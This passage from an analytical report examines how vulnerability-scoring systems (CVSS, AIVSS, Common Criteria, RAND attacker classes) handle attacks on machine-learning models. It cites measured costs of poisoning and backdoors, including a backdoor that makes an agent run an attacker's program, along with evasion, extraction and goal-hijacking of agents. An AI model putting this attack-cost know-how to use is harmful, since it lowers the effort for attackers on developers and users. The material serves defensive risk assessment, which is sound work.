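Version 4.0 abandons this formula. FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of metric values into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the severity of examples from each and built a table of scores from the resulting order. An 8 is therefore worse than a 4 in the experts' opinion, but not twice as likely to happen or twice as harmful. NIST (2022) judged the version 3 equation by a similar standard when it examined how well the equation captured the expert opinion of its maintainers. An equation could do that perfectly and still be poor at predicting attacks. (A separate system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days.)

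### Scoring an algorithm

Spring and colleagues applied CVSS to a weakness in the learning method, which the CERT Coordination Center describes in its note on gradient descent, VU#425163. The note has no CVE, so they scored it as if it had one, using version 3.1, which has four further metrics for impact. One of these, *scope*, records whether an attack can harm anything beyond the vulnerable component.

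| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | In some uses, an attacker can force the error remotely |
| Attack complexity | Low | Attackers can automate the method |
| Privileges required | None | Some systems accept inputs from anyone |
| User interaction | None | Nobody else has to act |
| Scope | Changed | A wrong answer can alter the behaviour of a car or robot that contains the model |
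| Confidentiality | None | Left out, to see whether it matters |
| Integrity | High | The attacker controls the answer |
| Availability | High | Forcing a self-driving car to change lanes could make it crash |

The exploitability sub-score is 3.89, the maximum. For impact, a "high" rating has a weight of 0.56 and "none" has a weight of 0, so the equations give:

Combined impact = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.806

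Impact sub-score = 7.52 × (0.806 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.806 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 5.76

Base score = 1.08 × (5.76 + 3.89) ≈ 10.4, which the rules cap at 10.0

The vulnerability gets the highest possible score even though the analysts ignored confidentiality. Spring and colleagues thought it more likely that CVSS was unsuitable than that the vulnerability was exceptionally bad, partly because people who work with industrial control systems, medical devices and robots had already complained that CVSS did not fit their fields.

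The trouble comes from FIRST's instruction to score the "reasonable worst case". An analyst can identify that case for a fault in a mail server, because mail servers have one main use. But gradient descent trains models for uses as different as steering cars and sorting holiday photographs, and an analyst who has to cover every use will always end up scoring the most dangerous one. The base score is also supposed to stay constant over time and across environments, yet the worst case for an algorithm gets worse whenever someone finds a more dangerous use for it. For example, Spring and colleagues point out that stickers on stop signs were not a vulnerability of machine learning until there were self-driving cars.

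The 10.0 score may not describe any real system, either. It combines the easy access of an online service with the harm of a car crash, but an attacker who has to put stickers on a road is not attacking over a network. Changing only the attack vector to "physical" lowers the score to 7.3.

The same algorithm could also be used in a program that sorts photographs on a home computer. To fool it, an attacker has to persuade the owner to save a doctored picture, which the program then misfiles. This scores 3.3, with a local attack vector, required user interaction, unchanged scope and a low impact on integrity. The weakness is the same, but the analyst has scored a product that uses the method instead of the method itself.

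CVSS does let an organisation make this correction, because its environmental metrics replace the published values with ones that suit a particular deployment. A defender of CVSS could fairly object that Spring and colleagues considered only the base score, which nobody should use alone. But while the environmental metrics refine an already useful base score for most software bugs, they contain nearly all of the useful information for an algorithm-level vulnerability. To set them, the organisation must also know that it has the vulnerability, and vendors rarely reveal which algorithms their products use.

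Giving each affected product its own identifier would allow separate scores, but the CVE rules call for a single identifier when there is no secure way to use a specification or function. Spring and colleagues concluded that, by the letter of the rules, VU#425163 should get exactly one CVE. Several of them, and some analysts at the coordination centre, thought it would fit better as a category of weakness, partly because nobody owns gradient descent. Treating it as a category would avoid the misleading 10.0, because analysts would score each product that has the weakness.

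### Fifty-six attacks on language models

If CVSS gives similar scores to very different attacks, a team cannot use it to decide which to deal with first. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) looked for this problem in 56 attacks on language models, eight of each of seven types: white-box jailbreaks, black-box jailbreaks, prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, poisoning, and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data).

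Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored every attack under four systems: CVSS, OWASP's Risk Rating, DREAD and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). DREAD rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, while SSVC is a decision tree that leads to a recommended action. Because expert scoring could have taken months or years, they had three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI) assign the scores. They then averaged the three answers for each factor, rounded the result and reviewed the reasoning behind the scores.

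They then measured how much each factor varied across the attacks. For the numerical systems, DREAD and OWASP, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For CVSS and SSVC, whose values are categories, they used entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of attacks with value *i*. If all eight attacks of one type have a network attack vector, the entropy is 0. If four have one value and four have another, it is 1.

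The scores varied little from attack to attack. Mansour Bahar and Wazan found that they varied least for factors that depend on a specific technical context or offer a fixed set of values, as in CVSS, while more general factors distinguished the attacks better. They conclude that language models need their own, more flexible metrics.

Some of this uniformity is probably correct. Most attacks on a hosted language model consist of text sent over a network, so an analyst should choose "network" for nearly all of them, which makes the metric accurate but no use for ranking. The two measures of variation are also hard to compare, because a scale from 0 to 10 has more room for variation than a choice between "low" and "high". This weakens the finding that general factors do better.

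The larger doubt is whether the scores are uniform because of the scoring systems or because of the language models that applied them. A model that is unsure about an unfamiliar attack may give a typical score, and averaging three scores reduces the variation further. Human review would not necessarily restore that variation, since a reviewer may accept a score that comes with a plausible argument, even where an expert scoring the attack from scratch would have chosen a different one.

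Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested the method on known software vulnerabilities and describe the results as closely aligned with the official ones. The models matched the official CVSS values exactly for seven of the nine CVEs in the comparison, but matched all four SSVC values for only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments. Such changes could explain why the models no longer rated two of the vulnerabilities as actively exploited, but not why they rated the technical impact of three others as partial instead of total. The CVSS matches are also weaker evidence than they look, because the official scores had been public for years and the models may have seen them in training, whereas the 56 attacks had no official scores.

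The study also had no independent ranking of the attacks by danger, so more variation in the scores is not necessarily better. Random scores would also vary a great deal. A stronger test would have several security experts score the same attacks separately, then compare their scores with the effort and harm measured in real systems.

### AIVSS and AI agents

OWASP has extended CVSS to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act through external tools. It announced version 0.8 of this extension, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The security company Spektion still listed 0.8 as the current version in mid-2026.

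OWASP starts from the CVSS 4.0 base score and adds an "uplift" for the features of the agent:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor total is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has validated.

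In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses carefully worded prompts to gradually change the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers without setting off any alarms. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is complex, needs active user interaction and does little direct damage. The assistant scores 1 on six factors (language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification) and 0.5 on autonomy, for a total of 6.5. With a threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. With no mitigation, the final score is 7.1, which moves the vulnerability from low to high severity.

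OWASP says the ten factors enlarge the "blast radius" of a vulnerability, which suggests that they measure harm, but several relate at least as much to ease of attack. The last column below sorts the factors by their main effect, a distinction OWASP does not draw.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | Both |
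| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud services | Harm |
| Language | Plans and uses tools directly in response to ordinary language | Ease |
| Context | Makes decisions from a wide range of outside signals | Ease |
| Non-determinism | Behaves variably, with weak safeguards | Unclear |
| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | Both |
| Persistence | Keeps memories between sessions | Both |
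| Identity | Can take on other roles or cross between customers' accounts | Harm |
| Multi-agent | Coordinates with many other agents | Harm |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or write and run code | Harm |

Autonomy affects both exploitability and impact because a human approver can stop an attack from succeeding and can also limit the damage. Memory affects both too, since it lets an attacker work on an agent over several sessions and lets the effects last. Non-determinism could raise or lower exploitability, because an unpredictable agent is harder to defend but also harder to attack reliably.

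This mixture makes an AIVSS score difficult to use in a risk assessment that estimates likelihood and impact separately. An assessor who enters the score as a likelihood will count some of the harm there and again under impact. The formula itself can also count a feature twice. In OWASP's example of an agent tricked into misusing its tools, the link to internal development systems raises the CVSS score through the impact on other systems and raises the uplift through the tools and multi-agent factors. In the goal-changing example, variable responses raise the uplift but also help make trial and error necessary, which lowers the CVSS score.

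None of the factors covers motive. The threat multiplier is the only input that reflects whether anyone is attacking, and it affects only the uplift. The agent tricked into misusing its tools has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9. Changing the multiplier to 0.5, for a purely theoretical attack, lowers the AIVSS score only to 9.7.

AIVSS also separates vulnerabilities less well than the CVSS scores it starts from. In OWASP's ten worked examples, one for each of its main categories of risk, CVSS rates three vulnerabilities critical, three high, three medium and one low, while AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. The formula makes this almost inevitable. For an agent with a factor total of 7.5, even a vulnerability with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets 7.3, which is high, if the multiplier is 0.97 and there is no mitigation. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same severity band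 as equivalent, so a team with several such agents could find that nearly all their vulnerabilities have the same priority.

OWASP calls the 0.67 floor for mitigation provisional. It also warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the difference between 5 and 6 may not mean the same as the difference between 9 and 10. The same objection applies to the AIVSS formula, which adds up ten ratings whose intervals may also be unequal and multiplies the total.

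The factors are more useful as a list of things to change. OWASP advises that when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, restricting the agent does more good than patching the vulnerability. If the assistant in the goal-changing example lost its long-term memory and its ability to alter its own goals, its factor total would fall from 6.5 to 4.5 and its score from 7.1 to 5.5. The exact numbers mean little, but the attacker would have to start again in every session.

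## Rating the effort an attack needs: certified products, cars and medical devices

CVSS can give the same complexity rating to an attack that takes an afternoon and one that takes a year, so it is little help in judging whether an attacker would find an attack worth the effort. Product certifiers use a finer scale of effort, which carmakers have adapted. The US regulator of medical devices also rates how easy an attack is, in its case because it doubts that anyone can calculate how likely one is.

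### Attack potential

Common Criteria (2022) is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards. Its evaluation method is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 18045. The maker states how strong an attacker the product should withstand, and evaluators look for attacks that such an attacker could carry out. They score five factors and add up the points to measure the effort an attack takes, which they call its *attack potential*.

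| Factor | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, then rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | General skill with this type of product and attack | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Information about this product's design | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
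| Window of opportunity | How long the attacker needs access, or how many copies of the product | Unlimited 0, under a day 1, under a month 4, a month or more 10 |
| Equipment | Hardware and software for the attack | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Harder attacks get higher totals. A total of 0 to 9 is "basic", 10 to 13 "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high" and 25 or more "beyond high". If a maker claims a product resists attackers of high potential and the evaluators break it with a 21-point attack, the product fails. An attack that takes longer than the time available to the attacker is not exploitable, whatever its other points. For example, a two-week attack on a secret key is useless if the key changes every week.

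Common Criteria illustrates the method with a terminal that locks for an hour after six wrong pass numbers. An attacker who paces their guesses can still try 60 of the 5,026 permitted four-digit numbers an hour, so finding the right one takes about 42 hours on average. A layman can do this with no special equipment or information, and the attack scores one point.

The scheme lets a product pass with a known weakness if exploiting it takes more effort than the assumed attackers can manage. That suits machine learning, where many weaknesses have no complete fix. But Common Criteria excludes attacks that rely on a flaw in a cryptographic algorithm. Evaluators check that the product implements the algorithm correctly but do not rate the algorithm itself. An evaluator of a trained model can't exclude the learning method in the same way, because many of the attacks worth rating exploit it.

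Motive does not earn points either, although Common Criteria describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation. According to Common Criteria, a highly motivated attacker suggests an imminent attack and an unmotivated one suggests no attack, but it is difficult to derive a probability from motivation between these extremes. The value of an asset is also a poor guide, because different people value it differently. The maker instead considers motive earlier, when deciding which attackers the product should resist. Using the points table without that step leaves motive out of the assessment.

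### Feasibility ratings for cars

The car-security standard ISO/SAE 21434 reuses the table. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that an assessor rates each route to an attack by its *feasibility*, which is high if the attack takes little effort and very low if it takes a great deal. One permitted method uses the five factors from ISO/IEC 18045. Some of these factors can be measured. For example, Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *WOLVES*, use simulation to estimate the window of opportunity for attacks on vehicles.

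The assessor then combines feasibility with impact to get the risk, without asking who would want to attack. This makes practical sense because a car may stay on the road for fifteen years, and its designers cannot know who will want to attack it in year twelve, but they can at least test how much work an attack takes today.

But feasibility is not a likelihood, because it mostly reflects the cost in the attacker's profit calculation and leaves out the gain. Suppose two attacks are easy, one that makes a car misread a stop sign and one that unlocks its doors. The misread sign gets the higher risk rating because it could kill someone, but thieves would have far more reason to unlock the doors. Impact can substitute for motive only where the attacker gains roughly what the victim loses.

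ISO/SAE 21434 also lets assessors derive feasibility from the CVSS exploitability metrics, or from the attack vector alone, and the choice of method can change the feasibility rating. A sticker on a road sign has a physical attack vector, so its CVSS exploitability sub-score cannot exceed 0.9 out of 3.9, even if the sticker takes ten minutes to make. Under the points table, the same attack would be rated very easy.

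### Why the FDA prefers exploitability to probability

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) sets out what the agency expects from makers before they sell a device, including devices that contain AI. It states that it is "not possible to assess and quantify the likelihood of an incident occurring" from historical data or modelling. Makers should instead assess exploitability, separately from the ordinary safety assessment, which uses probabilities. The recommendations are not binding, although US law requires makers of internet-capable devices to submit security information. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA issued the February 2026 revision under a procedure for minor changes, so the position is probably not new.

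The FDA was less categorical about devices already in use. Its *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) calls the probability of an exploit "very difficult" to estimate in many cases. Without data, a manufacturer may use a reasonable worst case or set the probability to one, though setting every probability to one would rank vulnerabilities by harm alone. The FDA accepts both approaches but suggests using a scoring tool such as CVSS instead.

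The maker then compares exploitability with the severity of harm to patients, which runs from "negligible" (temporary discomfort) to "catastrophic" (death), and decides whether the risk is controlled or uncontrolled. In one of the FDA's examples, a researcher publishes code that exploits a database in a laboratory analyser. The attack is easy, but it lets an intruder read patient records, not change them. The maker rates the risk as controlled because the FDA does not count a loss of privacy as patient harm in this assessment. By the same logic, an attack that extracts patient records from a diagnostic model would be rated less severe than one that makes the model miss a tumour.

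For an uncontrolled risk, the FDA says it will not enforce its reporting rule if the maker meets several conditions, including telling customers within 30 days and distributing a fix within 60. Nobody can remove an algorithm-level weakness in 60 days, but the FDA accepts that a safeguard outside the device can be a long-term solution if it makes the risk acceptable. For example, a hospital could restrict who can send images to the model.

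The FDA's 2026 wording goes too far if it means that nobody can ever estimate a likelihood. Ordinary software vulnerabilities have a long enough record for forecasting, and a model of the attacker's choices can at least show how a defence changes the chance of an attempt. The wording is much more reasonable for a new attack on a diagnostic model, which may have no past cases to count. Even then, rating exploitability still requires prediction. The FDA warns that if a tester can exploit a vulnerability before release, attackers will probably find it easier to exploit as the device ages. It therefore asks makers either to assume the worst case or to justify a rating that holds for the device's whole life.

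### The five factors for machine learning

Common Criteria acknowledges that its points are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Certifiers already make such adjustments. For example, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, treats the number of sample devices an attacker needs as a separate factor. The factors also apply fairly naturally to machine learning.

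| Factor | What to estimate | Little effort | Great effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time for queries and for optimising the malicious input or data | Pasting in a known prompt | Months of queries or trial training runs |
| Knowledge | White-box or black-box access | A model anyone can download | The parameters of a closed model |
| Window | Rate limits, account checks and data-collection dates | An unmonitored public service | Data that a developer collects once, on a secret date |
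| Equipment | Computing power | A laptop | A large cluster |
| Expertise | The tools available | A free program that runs the attack | A method that only specialists can carry out |

Rate limits and account monitoring can raise an attack's rating without any change to the model. Suppose an evasion attack needs 2,500 queries. At 60 an hour it takes about 42 hours and scores 1 point for time. At 60 a day it takes six weeks and scores 7. If the provider also watches for unusual accounts, the attacker must go unnoticed for more than a month, which adds 10 points for the window of opportunity. The total is then 17, which moves the attack from basic to moderate. But an attacker who can open ten accounts needs only about four days and avoids most of those points, so the defence depends more on how hard it is to open an account than on the limit itself.

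A closed model's parameters might count as sensitive or critical knowledge, but an attacker who can prepare the input on a public model doesn't need them. Common Criteria allows such substitutions and tells evaluators to use the combination that requires less effort. An assessor should therefore ask what the easiest working version of the attack requires, which may be much less than what the version in a research paper requires.

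The equipment scale has aged. Common Criteria gives hundreds of linked PCs as an example of specialised equipment, but an attacker can now rent comparable computing power by the hour. The rental price is probably a better measure. Expertise can also fall quickly, because once someone releases a tool, its users no longer need the skill of the person who wrote it. (AI systems that find and exploit flaws may speed this up.)

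The points table has no factor for luck, although evaluators may cite luck to justify a different rating. One solution for attacks that work only some of the time is to convert the success rate into the average time needed to succeed. A prompt that works once in a thousand tries takes about 17 hours on average at 60 tries an hour, which scores no points. If a poisoning attack works one time in ten and the developer retrains twice a year, success takes an average of five years and scores the maximum 19 points. The prompt is less reliable but much easier, because each failed try takes a minute rather than six months.

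### Two attacks rated

The Common Criteria table can give very different scores for the same attack on a model. Two examples, with assumed times and skills, illustrate this. In the first, a developer trains an image classifier on a public dataset of web links. An attacker buys some of the lapsed domains the links point to and puts altered images there, so that the model learns to misread any picture containing a certain mark. In the second, an attacker puts a printed patch on a stop sign so that a car's classifier mistakes the sign for something else.

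| Factor | Poisoning, counting only active work | Poisoning, counting the wait | Patch made on a public model | Patch that needs the car's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two weeks: 2 | Four months: 13 | Two weeks: 2 | Two months: 7 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 |
| Window | Under a day: 1 | Over a month: 10 | Under a day: 1 | Under a day: 1 |
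| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **6, basic** | **26, beyond high** | **6, basic** | **25, beyond high** |

The poisoning score depends on whether waiting counts as effort. The attacker works for two weeks, then keeps the domains until the developer downloads the images, four months after the attack began. Common Criteria defines elapsed time as the total time an attacker takes, including the time spent sustaining the effort, so an evaluator could reasonably count all four months. But waiting costs the attacker little more than a registration fee. For predicting whether anyone will try, the lower score is more sensible, unless the attacker needs a result by a certain date. (The next section gives measured costs for attacks of this kind.)

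The effort needed for the patch attack depends on whether a design that fools a public model also fools the one in the car. If it does, the attacker needs only a laptop, a printer and a few minutes at the roadside. If it doesn't, they may have to buy the car's camera unit and extract the model from it. The score for that case, in the last column, is debatable because it includes points for the time, skill and equipment needed to extract the model and also knowledge points for the secrecy of its contents, which arguably counts one obstacle twice. Without the knowledge points, the total is 18, or moderate.

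Both scores also depend on what counts as success. Making a classifier misread one photograph may not be enough to make a car drive through a junction, since the car may take many pictures as it approaches and check them against a map. Under Common Criteria, if an experiment reveals a few bits of a secret key, the evaluator must also consider how the attacker would get the rest. An assessor of the patch should likewise rate the effort needed to change what the car does.

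The ratings would change again if someone published a file for a patch that works on this car. Anyone could then print the patch within a day, and the hardest version of the attack would fall from 25 points to 1. A carmaker that rated the attack at 25 during design would not know this unless it kept watching for such files.

On the scale used for cars, the low total means high feasibility and the high total means very low feasibility. An average of about 16 would hide this disagreement and describe neither version of the attack. It is more useful to record both totals with the assumption that explains the difference, then test that assumption. The carmaker can do this by printing patches designed on public models and driving past them.

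### Rating by attacker

Another approach is to start with types of attacker and ask what each could do. The US research organisation RAND (2024) did this for the theft of model weights, the learned parameters that would let a thief run a model without the developer's restrictions. It defined five classes of attacker by the resources each can put into a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
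|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 people with varied skills | One year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
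| 5 | 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

RAND listed 38 ways of stealing model weights or helping to steal them, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to military takeover. It used workshops and interviews with 32 experts to score how feasible each way is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Eight of the 38 are probably infeasible for the lowest three classes but feasible for at least one of the top two. A company worried only about criminals can therefore leave out some defences that it would need against a state.

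RAND defines each score as roughly the chance that a single operation can carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic security. The score already includes the chance that the weakness exists and the attacker's willingness to use this route, given its cost and risk, if the theft requires it. An assessor who multiplies the score by a separate estimate of that willingness will count it twice. The assessor still has to estimate whether anyone wants to steal the weights at all.

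The scores also summarize expert opinion. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of views, not a mathematical average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about physical break-ins, human spies, supply chains and what states can do. For attacks specific to AI, such as model extraction, most agreed that feasibility was highly uncertain. The ratings are therefore least reliable for the attacks on which an AI developer has the least other evidence.

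Even so, RAND's approach corrects a weakness in attack potential, which counts the time to develop an attack from scratch. An assessor might estimate that a way to break into the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to develop or buy, but an intelligence agency that routinely maintains such tools can reuse one for much less. Effort depends on what the attacker already has, so a single score for an attack will overstate the difficulty for some attackers.

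RAND has since extended the work to the ideas behind AI systems, such as new training methods, which can leak in a sentence, unlike the terabytes of weights in a frontier model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, keep the same five classes and budgets but list 44 routes, including former employees and people who coax secrets out of researchers in conversation. Their experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class, even the amateurs.

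The 2026 report adds to the 2024 framework without replacing it, so the scores for stealing weights still date from 2024. RAND warned at the time that feasibility could change substantially. The budgets in the table can stay the same, but one person can probably do more with $1,000 and a few days now that AI tools have improved. A company using the scores now should therefore check the lower attacker classes first.

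## Measured effort to attack training data and models

RAND's experts were least sure about attacks specific to AI. For several of these attacks, researchers have measured the effort by counting the documents, queries, attempts or hours involved. Each count applies only to an attacker with the access assumed in the test, and a real attacker may have more or less.

| Attack | Usual measure of effort | Access that tests often assume |
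|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Number of altered documents, and the cost of getting them into the training data | Adding documents, without seeing the rest of the data |
| Evasion | Size of the change to the input, and number of queries | Anything from full knowledge of the model to its answers alone |
| Model extraction | Number and price of queries | Sending queries and seeing answers, sometimes with the model's confidence in them |
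| Prompt injection | Success rate by number of attempts | Placing text that the model reads, and often seeing what it does next |
| Jailbreak | Success rate by number of attempts, or hours of expert work | An ordinary user's account |

### Poisoning

The best-known cost estimate for poisoning comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which calculated the price of the lapsed-domain attack described in the previous section. In 2022, an attacker could have replaced 0.01% of the images (about 40,000) in LAION-400M, a public dataset of links to 400 million images, by spending $60 on domains.

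The $60 only pays for getting the images into the dataset. An assessor also needs to know how much altered data it takes to change a model. Researchers used to express this as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, an AI developer; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models; and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

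Researchers trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text to teach the models a *backdoor* (also called a trojan) that made them produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text, so a developer cannot rely on a huge dataset to dilute the poison.

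Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is later training on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. If the company retrains its mailbox assistant on old emails, having many honest customers may give it little protection. However, the test assumes more access than a customer has, because the attacker wrote both the request and the reply that the model should learn, while a customer writes only the email.

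Anthropic described the backdoors behind the 250-document figure as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor that did have to survive this training. The backdoor caused an agent that works by typing commands to download and run the attacker's program. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words). They gave the model 32 tries at each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the model issued the command at least once. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the attack on the largest model succeeded for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's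 name, and for 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols placed in text the agent would read.

At 0.1%, the attacker needs about 500,000 documents. With 2,500, the rare-string attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, and Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger at that level. Those 2,500 short documents hold about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 longer ones. An amount of text that reliably taught models to produce gibberish therefore had only a slight effect when the aim was to take over a computer. (The comparison is rough, since the studies used different models. The 1.4% also comes from one training run, and runs varied: at 0.1%, this run reached 20%, while the average of three was 10.5%.)

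An attacker who wants 250 documents in a training set has to plant many more, because most will never reach it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment on a public web page would end up in the training data:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes filters)

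= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. At this rate, 250 documents would require attempts on nearly 200,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. These figures may overstate the effort because they include the 97% of pages that take no comments, which an attacker can skip. Without those pages, the attack would take about 6,300 comments. But Graf and colleagues simulated the attack by replacing existing comments in saved pages, so the figures don't account for new comments that moderators or spam filters would delete.

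Some developers use a model to rewrite text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The 250-document result therefore does not apply to a developer who rewrites all its data.

It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues' file-path attack grew stronger with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, and larger models kept less of it after further training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept under 15%. All of these models are far smaller than leading commercial ones.

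*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) links overall damage to a model's performance with the poisoned share of its training data, and finds that the damage also depends on how far training has progressed. The number of poisoned documents may therefore be the wrong measure for attacks meant to make a model worse at everything.

### Evasion

Evasion tests usually limit how much the attacker may change an input. A common limit, written ε, is the most that any single feature, such as the brightness of one pixel, may change. If an attack works when ε is small, the attacker can fool the model with changes that people are unlikely to notice.

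elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, attacked about 2,200 versions of a network intrusion detector, a model that tries to pick out hostile traffic. Success rose with ε, whatever the number of layers in the model. Models with more layers were easier to fool, and so, beyond about 30 features, were models with more features, because the attacker could spread small changes among them.

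The attacker in these tests had white-box access, which elShehaby and Matrawy call "highly unrealistic" because outsiders normally cannot even query such a detector. The tests also altered the detector's inputs directly, whereas a real attacker has to send traffic that produces those inputs. For example, one input records the region a connection goes to, and software can change it to a fractional value that no real connection would produce.

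An attacker without white-box access can design the input on a substitute model. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) uses *transferability* to mean the share of inputs fooling the substitute that also fool the target. If an attack fools the substitute 90% of the time and has a transferability of 40%, it fools the target 36% of the time. An assessor who used the white-box figure of 90% would overstate the chance of success by a factor of 2.5. An attacker who can also query the target can recover some of this loss by testing many inputs and keeping the ones that work.

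Physical attacks lose more of their effect because distance, angle, light and printing all change what a camera records. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues measured this in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). They used white-box access to a road-sign classifier to design black and white stickers for a stop sign. The classifier then misidentified the sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car.

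The stickers fooled 84.8% of frames, but how often they would fool a car depends on how it combines readings across frames. If one correct reading is enough to make the car stop, the attack has to work in every frame. With 20 frames and independent errors, the chance of that is 0.848²⁰, or about 4%, though the true figure is probably higher because neighbouring frames look alike. If the car stops only when it reads the sign correctly in most frames, the same stickers would nearly always work.

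Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). Some attacks worked every time on particular systems, but overall success was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attack meant to hide the sign has to prevent recognition from the moment the sign comes into view.

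### Extraction

Extracting a model through its public interface costs roughly the number of queries times the price per query. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them about training a substitute for an image classifier on the classifier's answers. They sorted the 47 by the number of queries each attack used, in bands that extend beyond a million.

These counts are hard to compare because the attackers start with different advantages. Some have images from the same source as the target's training data, while others have unrelated images or none. Attackers who see the model's confidence in every possible answer also learn more from each query than those who see only its answer. Oliynyk and colleagues concluded that researchers could fairly compare only a small fraction of the attacks. Few of the papers stated their assumptions about the attacker.

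The number of queries also depends on what the attacker wants the copy for. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish *accuracy*, how often the copy gives the right answer, from *fidelity*, how often it gives the same answer as the target, including the same mistakes. A competitor who wants a working product needs accuracy. Someone preparing an evasion attack needs transferability, meaning that inputs that fool the copy also fool the target, and can use a copy that does the original task badly.

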